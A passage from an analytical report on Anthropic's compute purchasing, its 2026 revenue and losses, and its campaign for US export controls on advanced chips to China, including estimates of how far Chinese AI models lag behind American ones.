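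If revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. A forecast can easily be off by that much. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. Amodei prefers to err on the low side because ordering too much can destroy a company, while ordering too little means losing some sales and research. He said that Anthropic had bought enough computing power for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for another full tenfold year.

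Amodei also argues that an AI company's profit in a given year mostly reflects an error in forecasting demand. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, using half for training and half to serve customers. The customers pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the unused chips go to research, and the company trains stronger models but loses money. If demand is higher, serving customers takes chips away from research, and profits rise.

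Patel asked why a lab that believed in fast progress would not put more than half of its compute into training and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that returns are logarithmic. In the example, going from 50% to 70% costs $20 billion a year and gives 1.4 times the training compute, which adds about 3 points on his illustrative curve. He thought the money might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

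He also expects the industry to settle at three or perhaps four firms, as cloud computing has. A newcomer would need something like $100 billion and rare expertise, and its entry would lower the profits that attracted it. He argued that with so few firms selling distinct models, competition would not push margins to zero. On this view, a lab needs enough compute to take part but can survive without owning the most. This forecast is milder than the 2023 pitch, in which no one could catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026.

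### Patel's objection

Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run one. He argued that the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI if existing companies were slow to hire them. Patel concluded that Amodei's caution made sense, but for someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away.

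"That's just not my view," Amodei replied. He found it hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions of dollars before 2030. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and would triple that each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, so the industry was already on course for the spending that Patel expected. A single company could not go much faster, because a one-year delay in the arrival of the geniuses would then bankrupt it.

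The reply works if there is a lag between having the geniuses and being paid for their work. Amodei thinks there is, because large companies take time to adopt even easy tools and clinical trials take time to run. Patel doubts that such delays would matter much to workers that good. They disagree less about when the technology will arrive than about how quickly it will pay for itself, which a lab's revenue measures fairly directly.

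Amodei also said in the interview that Anthropic was buying an amount "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying", though somewhat less than some of them. Six weeks earlier his sister had spoken of "a fraction". Both descriptions fit a company with 74% of OpenAI's capacity, but they leave very different impressions. He was also talking about orders for future years, while she was talking about the past.

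### What happened in 2026

Demand came close to the scenario that Amodei had declined to buy compute for. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and, reportedly, $65 billion by the end of July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion on October 31, nine times the rate ten months earlier. Anthropic ran short of compute, limited how much its subscribers could use Claude, and looked for more chips.

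In April Anthropic expanded its contracts with its two main suppliers. According to the investment site inter.capital, they cover up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPUs, which Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031. Most of this would arrive too late to help in 2026, so in May Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. xAI was one of the few labs able to build data centres on this scale, but its models sold less well than Anthropic's. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025. By October, Forlini reports, further deals had raised the possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion through 2029.

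Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed in November, showed the cost of this compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the filing, puts the short-term purchases at $5 billion, about half the quarter's compute bill. But Anthropic also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the more expensive compute.

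The second-quarter profit is what Amodei's simplified model predicts for a company that ordered too little compute, but the third quarter fits the model less well. In the model, the stock of chips is fixed, so strong demand takes chips away from research and raises profits. In practice, Anthropic could buy more chips at short notice at a premium, and underordering raised its costs.

Anthropic has since ordered far more compute. The November filing lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, most of it for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A later filing raised the commitments to $900.9 billion, of which Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106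 billion a year. If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $183 billion a year in sales, more than twice its October rate. Its customers, meanwhile, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Amodei had warned about this kind of exposure, although Anthropic has more protection than in his example. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or terminable, and either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But SpaceX could also use that right to withdraw its chips before the replacements are ready.

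### Does "more with less" still describe Anthropic?

The claim is no longer true of capital. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had larger cash reserves than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

The compute gap has narrowed and may be closing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing 3x a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter bill amounts to nearly $40 billion a year, about 80% of OpenAI's figure, though Anthropic was paying inflated prices for half of its purchases. OpenAI was still ahead in future orders in September, with $750 billion against Anthropic's $517 billion, according to *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B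 Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's total has since grown by almost three-quarters, but analysts count such commitments in different ways.

Anthropic's record on having the best models was mixed in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Claude's practical quality suffered in the third quarter, when users disliked several Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, though Fable scored 17 points higher on tasks from Epoch's own work.

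The scaling laws predict a near tie between labs with similar budgets when their methods are equally good. If Anthropic had kept the 2.5x advantage it needed in 2025, near-parity in compute should have put it about 6 points ahead on Amodei's curve. It may have lost that advantage as rivals' methods caught up, or it may never have had one outside coding. The new chips may also have arrived too late to affect Fable 5.2, in which case the effect will appear in later models.

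Over the longer period, Anthropic seems to have gained compute because its models were good at least as much as the reverse. It sold coding tools that businesses wanted, then ordered chips with the revenue and the investment that revenue attracted. In the conversation *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel extends this reasoning to the whole market. He argues that the two labs earn more from each chip than other buyers do and can therefore outbid them. If his forecast is right, smaller labs will soon measure their lack of compute against Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

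## Why Anthropic wants chips kept from China

Dario Amodei wants Washington to tighten its export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, even though Anthropic has succeeded with fewer chips than OpenAI. If a lab can come first in coding on about 40% of a rival's budget, withholding chips may not keep Chinese labs behind. Amodei called the cost analysis in his DeepSeek essay a preamble to discussing export controls.

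### The argument

The policy half of Amodei's essay can be set out in steps:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will have that many chips.
3. Chinese chips will not compete with American ones any time soon.
4. Smugglers can get tens of thousands of chips into China, but not millions.
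5. Well-enforced export controls therefore decide whether only the US and its allies have such AI, or China has it too.
6. If both sides have it, China could devote more talent and capital to military uses and take a commanding lead. If only the American side has it, the lead might last, because AI can help to build better AI.
7. Democracies should lead, so the US should tighten the controls.

Outsiders can partly check the claims about compute, which cover chip numbers, Chinese production and smuggling. The claims about what China would do with equally capable AI, and about who ought to lead, are political, so a reader could accept all of Amodei's figures and still reject his conclusion. He says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical and economic benefits of AI.

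Amodei's own account of falling costs leaves a gap in his argument for export controls. If the cost of a given level of ability falls 4x a year, a model that needs two million chips in 2027 needs 500,000 a year later and 125,000 the year after that. Export controls can delay China from reaching that level but can't prevent it, which is why he says the American monopoly may be temporary. The case for controls then depends heavily on whether a lead of a year or two can be made permanent, and scaling laws aren't relevant to that question.

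He also considered only two ways China could get chips, by making them or smuggling them. He did not consider renting them abroad, which Anthropic later treated as a major loophole.

The premise about smuggling now looks somewhat weaker. Amodei wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At about $24,000 per H100, that would buy at most about 100,000 chips. This is more than "a few tens of thousands" but far short of millions, and the authorities did find out.

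### What Anthropic asked for

The campaign began with a newspaper article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, in which Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming administration to maintain strong export controls. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. He and Amodei predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science.

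In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) gave the White House science office a more detailed list. It asked the government to:

- ban sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China
- require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips
- lower the number of chips that buyers in many countries could order without a licence, then 1,700 H100s or about $40 million worth
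- give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls

The H20 is worse than the H100 at initial training but very good at generating text. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts, so the chip had become more useful for training than the restrictions on its design implied.

The licensing threshold came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with few limits, most other countries with some, and adversaries with strict ones. Anthropic supported the rule in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published that April, and repeated its requests for a lower threshold and more enforcement money. It also wanted to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments.

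Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) bases its case for export controls on scaling laws. It estimates that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher. The only trend it gives for chip performance is a doubling every two years. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take more than six years, so the estimate must assume faster progress.

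Anthropic also wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My! Read NVIDIA's Criticism of Anthropic* (2025) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" and told American firms to concentrate on innovation. Nvidia is not a neutral party, since tighter rules cost it sales.

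Anthropic lost most of these arguments. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. The US government stopped sales of H20 chips to China in April but agreed in July to allow them again.

The next dispute was over a stronger chip, the H200. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, asked a Senate subcommittee to keep H200-class chips from China (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He also asked for countrywide limits on chipmaking equipment, matching rules from allies, and an end to remote access to American chips and models. He called chips and the tools to make them the most significant "controllable factor" in the competition. He described China as strong in other inputs, saying it added more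 than ten times as much net generating capacity as the US in 2024 and has a formidable supply of researchers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* similarly describes compute as one of the few inputs that are both scarce and open to supply-chain controls. Compute could therefore be the right target even if it were not the most important input.

Trump approved H200 sales to China within weeks. The US government was to receive a 25% cut, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, in an interview covered in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

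In its *2028* paper in May, Anthropic asked for action against smuggling, foreign data centres and gaps in the equipment controls. It also wanted Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks" are illegal. Anthropic uses the term for training one model on the outputs of another, obtained at scale through fraudulent accounts. In June, Amodei called two pending bills "a good first step". The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, and the OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China. He wanted democracies to share chips freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

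In September, Amodei (2026) gave export controls a new purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on AI companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up. He argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pass them. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but a lead of several months would not allow that much time. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarised his position as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

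US export controls are looser than he wants. By December 2025, Washington had ruled out selling China Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, but it has since allowed H200 sales. Nothing has replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide tiers. When Anthropic published its paper in May, American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could legally train on banned chips in another country.

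### The figures in the 2028 paper

Anthropic takes its main figures from other analysts. One estimate, based on the two companies' product plans, is that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, counting both the number of chips and their quality. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If both estimates are right, Huawei will make roughly one chip in 2026 for every three to five of Nvidia's.

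Chhabra had told the Senate that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that probably a hundred times as many American-designed chips were being made. Together, these figures imply that China produces 0.25% as much computing power as American designs provide, a sixteenth of the share in Anthropic's later paper. Both estimates support the claim that China cannot supply itself, but such a large difference suggests that outsiders know little about Chinese production.

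According to Anthropic, another study estimates that if the US tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This is less than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei, presumably because Chinese companies also use foreign chips they already own and chips from smaller domestic makers.

Anthropic says that closing the loopholes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It does not show a calculation, but a rough one is possible. Suppose the leader has g times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's effective compute (chips and methods together) grows by a factor of m each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after log(g) / log(m) years. If the follower's stock of chips stays fixed and better methods add 4x a year, as Amodei estimates, m is 4. In its Diffusion Rule comment, Anthropic cites an Epoch AI estimate that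 Chinese labs' training compute had been growing 3x a year. If that growth continues alongside the 4x from better methods, m is 12.

| American compute advantage | Lag if China's chip stock is fixed | Lag if China's compute grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4x | 12 months | 7 months |
| 11x | 21 months | 12 months |
| 25x | 28 months | 16 months |

An elevenfold advantage gives a lag of 12 to 21 months, so Anthropic's range is reasonable under its own assumptions. The upper end requires controls strict enough to stop China's chip stock from growing, which is unlikely even with better enforcement.

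The calculation also treats each country as a single lab. If four American labs split their country's compute evenly while China gave all of its compute to one lab, an elevenfold national advantage would leave each American lab with less than three times the Chinese lab's compute. Amodei argues that China could concentrate its resources on military AI, so he can't easily dismiss this possibility.

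### Why Chinese models trail by only months

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to put the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A gap this small seems to contradict Anthropic's claim that the export controls are "incredibly successful".

The Epoch AI analysis that Anthropic cited in 2025 found that American labs had increased their training compute 5x a year since late 2021, against 3x for Chinese labs. If the two had started level and kept to those rates, American labs would have had a tenfold advantage by the spring of 2026. By the same formula, that implies a lag of about 11 months, while a seven-month lag implies an advantage of only about 4x. The difference is a little over a factor of 2 in compute. Amodei says that labs sometimes find single improvements of that size, so one such improvement by Chinese labs could account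 for it. The inputs are rough, and Epoch AI considers some of its estimates for Chinese models speculative.

Anthropic attributes China's progress to Chinese labs getting more compute than the rules intend and copying the rest. It cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. These reports are good evidence that the loopholes exist and that leading companies use them, but they do not show how much of China's progress the loopholes account for.

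Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had caught three Chinese labs distilling Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A small amount of well-chosen data can matter a lot late in training, and Anthropic may have missed other accounts. Still, distillation looks more plausible as a major cause of MiniMax's progress than of DeepSeek's.

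The rival explanation for the small gap is that chip scarcity made Chinese labs efficient, and DeepSeek's V3 is the strongest evidence for it. But American labs with more chips could adopt V3's published methods. Because such methods improve everyone's models, they explain a lasting small gap only if Chinese labs keep finding better ones first.

Chinese executives mostly describe a shortage of computing power. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud division, who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem. In 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had also blamed the chip bans. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". These executives would benefit if Washington relaxed the rules, but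 they also have reasons not to reveal weakness to investors or to Beijing.

Liang also said that Chinese labs needed two to four times as much compute for the same results. Anthropic blames this on chip restrictions, but in the version quoted in its submission, Liang attributes part of the difference to less efficient use of data, which a chip ban does not directly cause. The remark is better evidence against the efficiency explanation, because it shows that in mid-2024 the head of China's most admired lab thought Chinese methods were behind. But he was speaking before V3, and DeepSeek may have closed much of the gap since.

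A shortage of chips and unusual efficiency are compatible, because a lab that is short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. New models do little to show which explanation is right. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, could owe its abilities to rented chips, distillation or better methods, and benchmark scores can't distinguish between them. Disclosure of the chips and training data would help. If Washington closed off remote access to chips and the lag grew well beyond seven months over the following year or two, that would strongly support Anthropic's explanation. H200 sales may test whether the lag shrinks when China gets more chips, if enough of them arrive.

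### Other objections

Critics say that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing's major chip programmes began years before the controls and have not closed the gap. Its Diffusion Rule comment says that the share of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips made without defects stayed at 20% between 2020 and 2025. But Brussels Report cites a December 2025 Reuters account that a prototype of the type of lithography machine needed for the most advanced chips had been built in Shenzhen. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially, and it cannot legally sell them to China. According to Reuters, the prototype had not yet produced a working chip.

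How much this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a Chinese chip industry that becomes competitive in the 2030s will be too late to affect the outcome that worries Amodei. If it takes another 15 years, the controls may have helped create a rival that no longer needs American chips.

Critics in both China and the United States accuse Anthropic of protecting its business. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who argues that Anthropic wants protection from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. It also quotes the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who says that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, because export controls weaken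 its competitors and leave the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China available to American buyers, including Anthropic, which ran short in 2026.

Anthropic points out that it has also given up revenue. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, and Chhabra testified that to his knowledge no other frontier lab had gone that far. The refusal shows some willingness to lose money for its position, although Anthropic has not said how much. Nvidia has the opposite interest, so neither company's motives help much in judging whether chips should be kept from China.

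The most serious objection is that seeking a commanding lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, before the lead became lasting. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American labs use, so a war there could destroy the lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames much of the rivalry on a belief that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins everything.

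Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that his support for export controls did not conflict with his fear of a race, because he was worried about a race between equals. Anthropic's *2028* paper argues that labs in a close race will cut corners on safety and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that Beijing will negotiate more seriously with a country that is well ahead.

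This addresses the danger of a close race but not Bauschard's point about how China would behave while falling behind. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the US seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Yet the White House announced an AI incident hotline with China that same month, so modest cooperation has been possible with many chip controls still in force. But those controls were looser than the ones Amodei wants, and the American lead was months, not years.
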